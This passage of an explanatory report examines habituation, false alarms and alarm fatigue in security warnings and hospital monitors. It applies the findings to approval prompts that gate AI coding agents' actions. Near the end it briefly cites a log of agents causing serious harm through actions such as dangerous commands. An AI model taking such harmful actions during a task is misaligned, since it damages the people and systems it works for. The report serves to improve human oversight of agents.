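Highlighting helped people the first time they saw a warning. *When information security depends on font size* (Ebert, Ackermann and Bearth, 2022) likewise found that larger warning text in a cookie banner increased the share of people who protected themselves by roughly 65%. The repetition experiment suggests that such gains can disappear once people are used to the design. Designs that require an action kept much more of their effect when repeated.

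With the ordinary dialog, the suspicious name made almost no difference even the first time. Of the 53 people who installed the suspicious software, 44 could not pick out the publisher's name from a list afterwards. They had probably dismissed many similar dialogs on their own computers, although the experiment itself had not habituated them.

### Warnings people have never seen before

Generalization of habituation could explain this result. Vance and colleagues measured how quickly it can develop in the 2019 experiment in which people sorted pictures of Batman. Participants responded faster and faster to the routine notification until their times levelled off after about four showings. Each person then saw one security warning that they had not seen earlier in the experiment.

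A request to share the user's location looked most like the routine notification. About 25% of people accepted it when it came first, compared with about 46% of those who had already dismissed 14 notifications. A request to install a browser extension looked somewhat less similar, and its acceptance rate rose from 25% to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Acceptance did not rise for two dialogs that looked quite different, one for saving a program and one for opening a spreadsheet with macros, small programs that can carry malicious code.

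These dialogs also differed in content. Only about 3% of people agreed to save the program even when that dialog came first, perhaps because it seemed more dangerous or had nothing to do with sorting pictures. Similar appearance is a plausible cause of the carry-over, but this experiment could not separate its effect from that of content.

Vance and colleagues published a larger test in 2025, also called *The Fog of Warnings*, with two field experiments and one in a scanner. Habituation again spread from ordinary notifications to security warnings, but less so when the warnings looked different or required a different action. The effect of requiring a different action fits the success of swiping and retyping, since neither lets people answer with their usual click.

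The theory implies that if an agent gave every approval prompt the same striking design, people would soon form a mental model of that design too. The design would keep its advantage only if most prompts looked different or the agent showed few prompts.

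## How do false alarms change the way people respond?

People pay less attention to an alert the more often they see it, whether or not it is right. They also learn from false alarms to distrust alerts, which makes them respond more slowly or less often. The size of this effect depends mainly on what share of the alerts are true and whether people can check an alert before answering it.

### Why accurate detectors produce mostly false alarms

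The positive predictive value (PPV) of an alert is the share of alerts that point to a real danger:

PPV = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Suppose that one agent action in 1,000 is dangerous. A gate, meaning the program that decides which actions need approval, flags 99% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the safe ones. Over 100,000 actions:

- 100 actions are dangerous. The gate flags 99 of them and misses one.
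- 99,900 actions are safe. The gate flags 4,995 of them.
- The developer therefore sees 5,094 prompts, of which 99 are real. The PPV is 99 ÷ 5,094, or 1.9%.

If the agent asked about every action, 0.1% of the prompts would be real alarms. The gate removes 95% of the prompts and makes each remaining one about 19 times as likely to be real, but 98% of them are still false alarms.

The general formula uses the base rate *b*, the share of dangerous actions flagged *h* and the share of safe actions flagged *f*:

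PPV = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When danger is rare, safe actions are so numerous that even a small *f* produces more false alarms than there are dangerous actions. Catching the last 1% of dangerous actions would raise the PPV only from 1.94% to 1.96%. Flagging fewer safe actions raises it much more, as the table shows for the same 100,000 actions.

| Gate | Prompts | Real dangers among them | PPV |
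|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about everything | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Flags 99% of dangerous and 5% of safe actions | 5,094 | 99 | 1.9% |
| Flags 99% of dangerous and 1% of safe actions | 1,098 | 99 | 9.0% |
| Flags 99% of dangerous and 0.1% of safe actions | about 199 | 99 | about 50% |

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) also pointed out that automated detectors in general often have a low PPV (the share of alarms that are true), even when they are very sensitive and have strict thresholds. The same detector's PPV can also vary widely from place to place. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) used a simulated alarm that caught 80% of faults and wrongly flagged 40% of normal cases, and changed only how common faults were. The PPV was 10% when faults occurred in about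 5% of cases and 90% when they occurred in about 82%.

### Lost credibility and probability matching

In 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described how each false alarm makes the next alarm less credible. People then respond to it less, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues report that people in the experiment by Getty and colleagues mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but clearly slowed down when only 25% were.

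Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, measured how often people respond to alarms. Alarms interrupted 138 university students as they alternated between two computer tasks. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true, and the alarms also differed in urgency. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none, according to *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), the journal article on this work. Alarm urgency and task difficulty changed the response rate only modestly.

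People match probabilities in many other settings. Ellerby and Tunney's *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* describes a general tendency to spread choices across options even when this lowers the total reward.

Matching is a poor policy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a share *p* of the alarms are true and the person answers a share *r* of them at random, the share of correct decisions is *rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*). For a given *p*, this is a straight line in *r*, so the person gets the most decisions right by answering every alarm if more than half are true and ignoring every alarm if fewer than half are. Someone who matches sets *r* equal to *p* and gets fewer decisions right.

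| Share of alarms that are true | Correct if the person ignores all | Correct if the person matches | Correct if the person answers all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 96% | 2% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 75% | 25% | 62.5% | 75% |

This calculation gives equal weight to a missed danger and a needless response. If a miss is worse, the break-even point falls below one half, and it can make sense to answer every alarm even when most are false.

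Matching also makes approval rates hard to interpret. If 3% of an agent's prompts are dangerous and a developer refuses 3% of prompts at random, the approval rate is 97%, the same as the share of prompts that are safe. But the developer refuses, on average, only 3% of the dangerous actions.

### What people do when they can check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments to find out whether people match and what happens when they can verify an alarm. Participants worked in a simulated chemical plant control room, doing arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light signalled a faulty container, which the participant could send back for rework. The five groups had alarms that were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Participants practised on 100 containers with feedback and then learned the system's exact record. A correct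 decision about a container earned as many points as an incorrect one lost.

In one experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, the group averages looked much like probability matching. But 35 of the 56 students either answered at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%. Among students whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored nearly all of them, three answered nearly all, and 16 used a mixture. Students who used a mixture tended to respond more often than matching would predict. For example, they answered 66% of alarms when 50% were true.

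Far more people responded to nearly all or nearly none of the alarms here than in the experiment by Bliss. The practice and the exact figures may have helped them find the better policy, which is also more obvious when alarms are true 10% or 90% of the time. A group's average response rate can track the PPV, but this is weak evidence that individuals are matching their own rates to it.

Another 80 students could check an alarm against data that was always right. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, most people checked nearly all of them, nobody ignored more than 90%, and 98% of decisions about alarms were correct. But checking left less time for the arithmetic task, and students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed 19% fewer orders than similar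 groups who could not check.

Making each check take about 14 seconds changed little, but giving people a third task had a larger effect. With the extra task, three of the 12 people whose alarms were true 10% of the time ignored more than 90% of those alarms. People often check doubtful alarms when they have time, but some stop when they are busy.

Participants also treated the two kinds of error differently. When 90% of alarms were true, many accepted the 10% risk of reworking a good container without checking it first. When 10% were true, ignoring an alarm carried the same risk of letting a faulty container through, but participants nearly always checked, even though the points system gave them no reason to be more cautious.

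These results are encouraging for approval prompts, because the developer can read the proposed command before answering. However, reading a command doesn't always show whether it is safe, whereas the students' check always gave the right answer. Checking the 5,094 prompts from the gate described above would also take more than 11 hours, at eight seconds each. Even the least reliable alarms in these experiments were true 10% of the time, about five times as often as the prompts from that gate.

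### Responding to alarms and trusting silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting as if there is danger when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is acting as if there is none when the alarm is silent. A developer complies by stopping to examine an action when a prompt appears, and relies on the approval gate by letting the agent work unwatched the rest of the time.

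In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make an alarm less informative, while misses should reduce only reliance, because they make silence less informative.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group worked unaided, and another had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm sounded in all 40 of those trials but also in 32 of the 40 normal ones. The last group's alarm sounded in only eight of the 40 trials when the gauge left its safe range, but never sounded falsely. Both imperfect alarms were therefore right in 60% of trials.

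Misses affected only reliance. Students whose alarm missed faults responded to its true alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm. But they did worse at tracking because they kept checking the gauge themselves.

False alarms harmed students' performance both when the alarm sounded and when it stayed silent. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds to respond to a fault when the alarm was correct, compared with 0.91 seconds for students who had no alarm. They also tracked the target worse than the group with the perfect alarm, even in trials where their alarm stayed silent. They could have trusted that silence, because their alarm never missed a fault. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system, or that the more frequent interruptions may have disrupted the tracking.

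This experiment had only seven or eight people in each group, too few to settle whether false alarms generally reduce reliance. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that they did. In their experiment without checks, everyone whose alarm rarely missed a fault trusted its silence, even when 90% of its alarms were false. But they varied the reliability of alarms and silence together, so their design was poorly suited to finding such an effect.

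*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined results from many experiments. Compliance rose with the share of alarms that were true, and reliance rose with the share of silences that were correct. People also checked more often when the automation performed worse. There is therefore good evidence that false alarms reduce compliance, but their effect on reliance remains uncertain.

For an agent's user, lower reliance could mean watching the agent even when it asks for nothing. The user might then catch a danger that the gate misses, but would lose much of the benefit of having an agent work alone.

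### When is an aid worse than no aid?

The unaided students in this experiment did better than those with frequent false alarms. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to help, using 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored whether each aid significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a line relating the scores to reliability, the share of all cases in which the aid was right. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

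Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect instead of whether it was statistically significant. They found a similar crossover point of 65%, but with a much wider 95% confidence interval (39% to 72%). Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group. Without those two, the analysis would have had no crossover point. Rein and colleagues also found no reliable relationship between an aid's PPV and its benefit.

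According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, people may keep relying on an aid after its reliability falls below about 75%, even if they would perform better without it.

Neither estimate transfers easily to approval prompts, because overall reliability is a misleading measure when danger is rare. The gate in the worked example classifies 95% of actions correctly, far above either crossover point, yet 98% of its prompts are false alarms. A gate that never prompted would be right 99.9% of the time. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with a program that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. Its reliability was above their 65% threshold if they counted every case in which it correctly gave no alert, but below even the lower end of the interval if they counted none.

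### Controllers who kept responding

Air traffic controllers provide the best evidence against the simple rule that false alarms make people ignore warnings. Their displays show a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that nuisance alerts made up 62% of these alerts at American centers that handle aircraft between airports and 44% at facilities that handle traffic near airports.

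Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records for 497 conflict alerts. They determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long the controller took to respond and whether the aircraft came too close. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were not more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. The cry-wolf effect therefore appeared to be absent. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

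This evidence is important because it comes from professionals doing their ordinary work, but it conflicts less with the laboratory results than it seems to. About 53% of the alerts were true, and at that level many people in the laboratory also responded to most alarms. Controllers could also check each alert against their radar display, and being able to check nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect among students who had time to do it. A controller who has already noticed the conflict can also respond correctly without believing the alert.

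An agent's user usually has none of these advantages to the same degree. Most prompts are false alarms, and the user may not have been following the work closely enough to anticipate the dangerous command. A closer comparison is the West African airspace described in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. Controllers kept responding when about half the alerts were true, but it would be risky to assume they would do so when almost all are false.

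### Missing what seldom appears

People also overlook rare dangers even when no alarm has misled them. Psychologists study this with visual search, in which a person looks through a series of images for particular targets. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. Many later studies have also found this low-prevalence effect.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes two ways that rare targets seem to change people's behavior. People demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, so they make fewer reports, both correct and false. They also give up sooner on images in which they have found nothing. Both changes save time when almost every image is harmless, but they make a rare target easier to miss.

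*The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) extends this finding to much rarer targets, using records from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal items. Thirty of these each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. For items that appeared more than 1% of the time, the detection rate was 92%. Each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same amount.

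If an agent asks about every action and one in 1,000 is dangerous, 0.1% of prompts involve a real danger, a rate within the range of the game's rarest items. Players saw illegal items fairly often overall but still missed the kinds that seldom appeared, so a developer who regularly catches risky deletions might overlook an unusual command that uploads a password.

The 27% figure can't be used as a forecast for approval prompts, because a player scans a cluttered picture for a known object, while a developer reads one command and judges what it will do. Some misses in visual search also come from answering too fast. People who can correct their last answer can catch some of these mistakes, which suggests that they saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. An agent's user could make the same correction only before the command runs or if the action is reversible.

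## Can it be rational to ignore a warning?

When most alarms are false and checking them takes time, a busy person may do best to ignore them. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, applied similar reasoning to security advice in general, including browser warnings. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he argued that people are being reasonable when they reject such advice, because the effort of following it usually outweighs the harm it prevents.

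### Herley's argument

The first premise is that everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time and effort on it, often every day. Herley valued one hour from each of the 180 million US adults online at $2.6 billion, using twice the minimum wage, and complained that security experts treat users' time as free.

Harm, by contrast, falls on few people and usually only once. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average loss per user is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would waste time overall if it took each user more than a second a day to follow.

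Victims also often recover their money. US banking rules limited a customer's liability for most unauthorized transfers to $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days, even if the customer had been careless. Some large banks promised to refund everything. A customer who ignored advice about fraud was therefore mostly risking the bank's money.

Finally, nobody knew how much protection the advice gave. A strong password does not help if a malicious program records what the user types, and there was little data on how often weak passwords led to theft. In Dark Reading's *End Users Buck Security Advice For Economic Reasons*, Herley contrasts such security advice with the advice not to drive after six beers, which is based on data.

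These premises lead to a simple test. If an attack does harm *H* to each victim, and following the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δ*p*, the advice is worthwhile only if:

yearly cost of following it < Δ*p* × *H*

Herley thinks experts usually check only that advice lowers *p*, the share of users who become victims each year, by any amount (Δ*p* > 0). Any slightly useful advice passes this test. He thinks they also tend to describe the worst-case harm, *H*, when the average harm is only *p* × *H*.

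Herley recommended that those who write security advice drop outdated rules, rank the rest by importance and focus on the people most at risk. Herley also wrote at the end of the paper that the argument was not meant to encourage people to ignore security policies.

### Phishing and certificate errors

Herley put direct US losses from phishing at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each person online. By Herley's figures, 33 cents is worth about 2.6 minutes at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Phishing advice that takes each person longer than that to follow each year costs more than all the direct losses it could prevent.

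A second estimate is based on the time victims lose. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing in a year. If each lost 10 hours, the average loss across all users was 2.22 minutes. Spending one minute a day examining web addresses would take 365 minutes a year, which is 164 times as long. Users would spend time worth $15.9 billion to avoid $96 million in cleanup.

The one minute a day is an assumption, but the conclusion holds even at five seconds a day, which adds up to 30 minutes a year, about 14 times the expected loss.

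Herley makes a more extreme case against certificate warnings. Herley knew of no instance in which one had saved a user from harm. Phishing sites almost never used certificates, and the few that did had valid ones, since attackers preferred no encryption to setting off a warning. Herley concluded that approximately 100% of the certificate errors users saw were false alarms.

However, attackers avoid faulty certificates because browsers warn about them. If browsers stopped warning, or if everyone clicked through, attackers would have less reason to avoid them. A warning can therefore be useful even if it never catches an attack, and Herley accepted that browsers still need certificates. Approval prompts have less of this deterrent effect, because an agent that misreads an instruction is not trying to avoid being caught.

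Akhawe and Felt found that most users heeded malware and phishing warnings, which were nearly always right. This fits Herley's view that users respond to a warning according to how useful it is.

### The compliance budget

While Herley added up the burden on a whole population, *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) examined how individual employees decide whether to follow security rules. The researchers interviewed 17 people at two large companies and found that employees weigh the benefits and drawbacks to themselves, as well as what they believe the company gains or loses. They proposed that managers treat employees' willingness to comply as a limited budget and plan its use as they would plan spending.

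According to Sasse in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, perceived effort matters more than measurable effort, and it accumulates over the day's tasks. A person's response to one request therefore depends partly on how many came before it, including requests from unrelated software. Sasse's examples include employees who lost patience with screen locks and used mouse-jiggling devices to keep their computers unlocked.

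*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) reports a larger study at an energy company, with 126 interviews and 1,256 survey responses. Half of the employees shared passwords to get colleagues into systems quickly, and 53% had put sensitive data on unencrypted personal drives.

The survey described a team with a deadline whose members could not all open the files they needed. Getting permission would take about a week. The most popular solution, chosen by 32.6% of respondents, was to email the restricted files to the whole group, though the people who chose it rated it the second riskiest option. In their comments, most respondents described missing the deadline as certain to do serious damage and the security breach as only a possible problem. Habituation cannot explain this choice, because these employees had considered the risk and decided to accept it.

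A company can at least try to manage the demands on its employees' limited patience. Grossman, a technology columnist, argues in *Human factors* (2009) that managing the demands on the public is much harder, because the companies that make them have no reason to coordinate. A developer who uses agents from two companies has the same problem.

### What it costs to read approval prompts

Suppose a developer whose time is worth $60 an hour receives 100 approval prompts a day and needs 10 extra seconds to read each one properly. The extra reading takes about 17 minutes a day and costs $16.67. If it catches half of the dangerous actions and so halves the expected loss, it pays only when that loss would otherwise exceed about $33 a day, which is equivalent to one $3,300 incident every 100 working days.

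More generally, reading is worthwhile if:

prompts per day × cost of reading one < catch rate × expected daily loss

The table shows how the break-even point changes. It assumes that an agent with fewer prompts still asks about all of the dangerous actions.

| Prompts per day | Catch rate | Daily cost of reading | Break-even daily loss | Equivalent incident every 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | $16.67 | $33 | $3,300 |
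| 100 | 10% | $16.67 | $167 | $16,700 |
| 10 | 50% | $1.67 | $3.30 | $330 |
| 10 | 10% | $1.67 | $17 | $1,670 |

Even a conscientious developer has little reason to read commands if they cannot tell which ones are dangerous. Habituation also makes reading less worthwhile. If the catch rate fell from 87% to 55%, as it did in the three-week app experiment, the break-even loss at 100 prompts a day would rise from $19 to $30.

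The calculation leaves out the disruption each prompt causes. A prompt interrupts developers even if they approve without reading it, so the disruption doesn't affect their decision to read, but it is another reason for designers to ask less often.

### Rare disasters and other people's losses

Phishing losses were mostly small and recoverable, so averages were a reasonable guide. An agent with access to a company's live systems could do far more damage. If it causes a $1 million loss once in ten years, or about 2,500 working days, the expected loss is $400 a day. That is 12 times the break-even point, so the developer should read every prompt. Yet there is about a 90% chance that no such loss occurs in any one year, so a developer judging from experience would think reading the prompts is pointless.

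People also consider more than the average loss. They buy insurance even though premiums exceed the average payout, because some losses would ruin them. For the same reason, a small company could sensibly pay staff to spend more time reading warnings than the formula would justify.

Herley's warning about worst cases still applies. If the same disaster happened once in a thousand years, the expected loss would be only $4 a day. A list of past accidents, such as the one from Anthropic's internal log, shows that agents can cause serious harm but not how often they do, which we would need to know to calculate the expected loss.

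Whether ignoring a warning is rational also depends on who bears the loss. If the developer would bear only 5% of the $400 expected daily loss, their share is $20, and ignoring the prompts is rational for them but bad for everyone else. Herley's phishing estimate avoids this problem because it includes all the losses, whoever bears them. The point about bank refunds doesn't avoid it, because the customer's indifference is justified only if the bank's losses are left out.

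An employer has a financial reason to insist on careful reading, because it pays for both the developer's time and much of the damage. But Kirlappos and colleagues found that organizations reward productivity and rarely punish people for breaking security rules. They mention one company that threatens instant dismissal for such violations but would have to dismiss half its workforce every month if it carried out the threat.

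### How well do people judge the risk?

Herley claimed that users understand the risks better than experts do. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018), Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson tested how well people choose when they know the odds. Online workers managed a simulated bank account that could hold up to $5 in real money. The researchers told each worker that a simulated hacker had a 1%, 20% or 50% chance of emptying the account. Workers could turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a code from the user's phone at every login. They learned that it would stop either 50% or 90% of attacks.

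The researchers valued the workers' time at $4.97 an hour and calculated whether the extra protection was worth it. Choosing at random would have produced the better choice about 50% of the time. In the first round, 48% of the 125 people who finished made the better choice, and in the second, 58% of 107 did.

People chose better when the risk was high. In the highest-risk condition, 63% made the better choice in the first round and 75% in the second, compared with 33% and 46% in the lowest-risk condition. Protection was never worth the time at the lowest risk, so those who chose wrongly there were too careful. This fits poorly with Herley's expectation that people would reject protection that isn't worth the time.

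Outside an experiment, people rarely know the odds of harm. Kirlappos and colleagues found employees who believed that nobody could recover deleted files from a lost drive, and others who judged a shortcut safe because they had often taken it without harm. An approval prompt that shows only a command and a short description doesn't show how likely the action is to cause harm.

Herley's later statements are more cautious. In *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011), he says it is unclear whether the benefits of strong passwords outweigh the burden they impose. A later essay, *More is Not the Answer*, allows that users may misjudge the tradeoff but argues that this hardly matters when nobody can force them to accept it. This largely applies to approval prompts, because software can make a developer press a key before the agent continues but cannot easily make them think about the command.

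### When a few prompts carry most of the risk

Some prompts can also be worth reading even when reading all of them isn't worthwhile on average. Suppose the expected loss is $20 a day and nearly all of it comes from five of the 100 prompts. Reading all 100 costs $16.67 and saves about $10, so it isn't worth doing. Reading only those five costs 83 cents and still saves almost $10.

Redmiles and colleagues made a similar calculation for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. If everyone used two-factor authentication, every 1,000 workers would spend $275 worth of time a week to prevent $148 in losses. If only those who stood to gain used it, they would spend $32 worth of time to prevent $128 in losses. The researchers chose some of the inputs arbitrarily, so these figures only illustrate how much targeting could help.

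Herley makes the same point in *More is Not the Answer*, noting that identical browser warnings protect both trivial accounts and very valuable ones. The essay proposes that security advice be "effort-neutral", so that anyone who asks users for more effort in one place must ask for less elsewhere.

A developer can read selectively only if they can recognize the five important prompts among the 100. That normally requires at least a glance at every prompt, and habituation makes people pay less attention when they glance.

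### Deliberate refusal and habituation

Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its live customer database after using it only with test data. The approval prompts look the same, but the stakes are much higher. A developer who had judged the old prompts not worth reading now has a reason to read them and should start as soon as they learn of the change. A habituated developer may also learn of the change, intend to be careful and still overlook a dangerous command, because their attention declined through repeated exposure to the prompts rather than a judgment about the stakes.

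Earlier experiments show signs of both. People made fewer mistakes with repeated dialogs when they could lose money, as we would expect if they were ignoring warnings rationally. But the students in the app experiment were still worried about the risky permissions when they were catching far fewer of them, which suggests that they had not simply decided the permissions were harmless.

A person who has stopped reading prompts cannot learn from them that the commands have become more dangerous. Unless someone announces the change, that person may keep ignoring prompts after it has stopped being sensible. Even people who are told about a change may not fully adjust to it. In the bank experiment, people's first choice about two-factor authentication explained about 35% of the variation in their second, even though the researchers had randomly reassigned the odds and told them the new ones.

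Researchers could test whether people ignore prompts deliberately or through habituation or habit by raising the stakes for everyone and telling only half of the participants. If the announcement restores the catch rate, most people had been ignoring the prompts deliberately. If people can describe the new danger and recognize it when someone points it out, yet still approve it, habituation or habit is the more likely cause.

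## What has alarm fatigue in hospitals shown?

Hospital staff receive alerts far more often than browser users do, and a patient can die if they ignore an alert about a real danger. Most of the evidence concerns bedside monitors, which sound an alarm when a patient's heartbeat, breathing or blood oxygen looks abnormal, and prescribing software, which interrupts a clinician whose order might harm the patient. Most alerts from both systems lead to no action, but researchers know much less about how often ignoring them causes harm.

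### Why bedside monitors sound so often

A monitor compares each vital sign with an upper and a lower limit. If a reading stays outside these limits for a few seconds, the monitor sounds an alarm or displays a message. Separate software checks the heart's electrical signal for abnormal rhythms.

Hospital researchers usually call an alarm false only if the monitor has misread the patient. For example, brushing teeth can produce a signal that looks like a deadly heart rhythm. Other alarms, such as one for a brief dip in oxygen, are accurate but need no response. An alarm is actionable if it is accurate and calls for treatment or a second opinion.

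For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. Monitors for 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient with an unusually weak signal accounted for 45% of the alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

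Better software could have prevented many of these false alarms. In 91% of those for a stopped heart, at least one of the seven available signals clearly showed a heartbeat.

Accurate alarms were often unhelpful as well. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor produced 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate. It produced another 15,296 for an irregular rhythm that the patient had all the time.

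*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found that the share of hospital alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1% to 36% across studies. Newer equipment has not solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. The alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 of them, and some hospitals turned alarms off to spare their nurses.

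### Do needless alarms slow nurses down?

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, looked for a direct link between needless alarms and slower responses. They placed up to six cameras in each of 40 patients' rooms at a children's hospital and recorded 210 hours of care by 36 nurses. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, only 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward.

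The researchers then examined potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. For each one, they measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a door or window, and counted the patient's non-actionable alarms in the two hours before it.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
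|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

In intensive care, responses were much slower after many needless alarms. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. Only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward fell into the category with the most preceding needless alarms.

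The study was too small to adjust for nurses' workloads or how sick the patients were. A nurse who is busy with another patient responds slowly whether or not earlier alarms were needless.

The same team's larger study did not find the link. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the researchers recorded 38 nurses caring for 100 children and adjusted for other factors. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, but several other factors did:

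- **Type of alarm:** nurses responded to alarms for deadly heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms.
- **The patient's history:** they took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, and 10.7 minutes otherwise.
- **Staffing:** nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two took 10.6.
- **Family:** nurses took 6.3 minutes when no family member was in the room and 11.7 when one was.
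- **Experience:** nurses in their first year took 4.4 minutes, and more experienced nurses took 8.8.

The researchers concluded that nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to signal an emergency. This fits the laboratory finding that people respond according to how often alarms are true. The difference by experience is harder to interpret, because experienced nurses may be better at recognizing harmless alarms, or years of false alarms may have dulled their response in a way that a two-hour count cannot detect.

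Two other studies found small effects. In one, described by Paine and colleagues, nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest. That study found no link between response time and false alarms specifically. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analyzed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms in 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132 seconds. They took one second longer to confirm high-severity alarms when there were 128 more alarms an hour. However, staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient.

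There is good evidence that nurses leave many alarms unanswered for minutes, but the evidence that recent needless alarms cause the delay is mixed. These studies also suggest that professionals can keep responding quickly to a rare emergency if its alarm is clearly different from the others, a cue that users don't get when an AI agent presents every request in the same box.

### Deaths linked to alarms

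In 2010, a patient at a prestigious American hospital died after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, according to Drew and colleagues, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, according to ECRI (2013), a patient safety organization. Of these, 80 ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function and five in extra care or a longer stay. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) also cites more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years in a database kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

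These counts probably miss many cases, because hospitals underreport such events. They may also include deaths that alarm fatigue didn't cause, since "alarm-related" can cover cases in which an alarm had the wrong settings or sounded too much like another. Some deaths may appear in both databases, so adding the totals could count them twice. The counts also can't be converted into a risk per patient without knowing how many patients were monitored.

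### How often do clinicians override prescribing alerts?

Prescribing alerts resemble approval prompts more closely than monitor alarms do. When a clinician orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and displays an alert if it finds an allergy, an unusual dose or a conflict with another drug. The clinician can change the order or override the alert by continuing. Unlike a prompt to approve an AI agent's action, though, the alert concerns an action the person chose, as a browser warning does.

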